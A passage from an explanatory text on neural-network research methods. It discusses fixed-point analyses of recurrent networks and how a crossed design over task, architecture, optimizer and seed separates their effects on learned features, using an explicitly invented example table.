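2. started the network close to each one 100 times and recorded which fixed point it moved to;
3. drew a diagram with a node for each fixed point and an arrow for each possible move, weighted by how often it occurred;
4. measured the differences between the networks' diagrams.

The diagrams were very similar across architectures. The arrangement of fixed points also depended on the task. In a second task, the network had to produce a wave at a requested frequency, and for each frequency its activity followed a loop around a single fixed point. The task therefore nearly determines the arrangement of fixed points, while the geometry depends heavily on the architecture. If only one architecture had been tested, the geometry could have looked much more universal than it is.

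There are two reasons for caution. First, a network that has to hold eight memories indefinitely needs about eight stable states, so the stable states follow almost directly from the task. The unstable fixed points are more informative, because it is less obvious that every network should use them in the same way. Second, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have a different arrangement.

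All the networks learned by gradient descent with momentum, so another optimizer might have produced a different arrangement of fixed points. Varying the memory task gradually would also be useful. If the task determines the arrangement, networks with two streams should have four stable fixed points, and networks with four streams should have sixteen.

### Crossing the seed with the other choices

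In a crossed design, an experimenter trains networks with every combination of several choices. Suppose the choices are two tasks (classifying objects in the same pictures by shape or by colour), two architectures (A and B) and two optimizers (SGD and Adam). That makes eight combinations, or 80 runs with ten seeds for each. The table below gives invented counts of how many of the ten runs for each combination have each of four features.

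| Task | Architecture | Optimizer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | A | SGD | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shape | A | Adam | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shape | B | SGD | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shape | B | Adam | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | A | SGD | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Colour | A | Adam | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | B | SGD | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Colour | B | Adam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

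In the first combination, all four features appear in every run, so running more seeds could not distinguish them. The whole table shows that feature 1 depends on the task, feature 2 on the architecture and feature 3 on the optimizer. Feature 4 appears only when architecture A learns the shape task. If the experimenter had used only architecture A, features 1 and 4 would fall into the same class in the four-way table that compares seeds with tasks.

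Each comparison answers a different question:

| Runs that differ only in | What the comparison identifies |
|---|---|
| Seed | How much the feature varies when every deliberate choice stays the same |
| Task | The effect of the task with that architecture and optimizer |
| Architecture | The effect of the architecture on that task, with that optimizer |
| Optimizer | The effect of the optimizer on that task, with that architecture |

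Comparing these effects across the table shows whether one choice changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an interaction. With architecture A, feature 4 appears in every shape run and no colour run, while with B it never appears. Averaged over the whole table, it appears in half of the shape runs and none of the colour runs, which wrongly suggests that the shape task only makes it more likely. If we extend the earlier variance formula with terms for the architecture, the optimizer and the interactions, the variance of feature 4 divides equally among the task, the architecture and the interaction between them, with none from the seed.

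Starting with one combination and changing one choice at a time would take fewer training runs, but it can miss interactions. Someone who started with architecture B on the colour task and changed either the task or the architecture, but not both, would never see feature 4. The same problem arises with grid cells, since hexagonal lattices in Sorscher and colleagues' networks required both a particular kind of target and non-negative activations.

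The experimenter can add other choices in the same way. For the grid-cell dispute, the output format would need its own column, separate from whether the network does path integration. The experimenter could also split the seed into two columns, one for the initial weights and one for the data order. Every new column with two options doubles the number of runs, and some combinations may not train well. In Maheswaranathan and colleagues' wave task, one of the eight pairings of architecture and activation function didn't train well enough to include. When combinations are excluded, a feature found in all the remaining ones may look more universal than it is.

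Running more seeds also can't show whether a feature would appear in untested architectures. Feature 1 appears in all 40 shape runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 7% for these four combinations of architecture and optimizer. But the experiment includes only two architectures, and a third might solve the shape task without feature 1.

The shape task might not require feature 1, even in these two architectures. Ordinary training on the task could always produce the feature even though the networks could do without it, as with class-selective neurons. To test this, the experimenter could save each network at several points in training to see when the feature forms, then train new networks with a penalty against it. If the new networks classified shapes just as well, the task would explain why the feature appears but would not require it.
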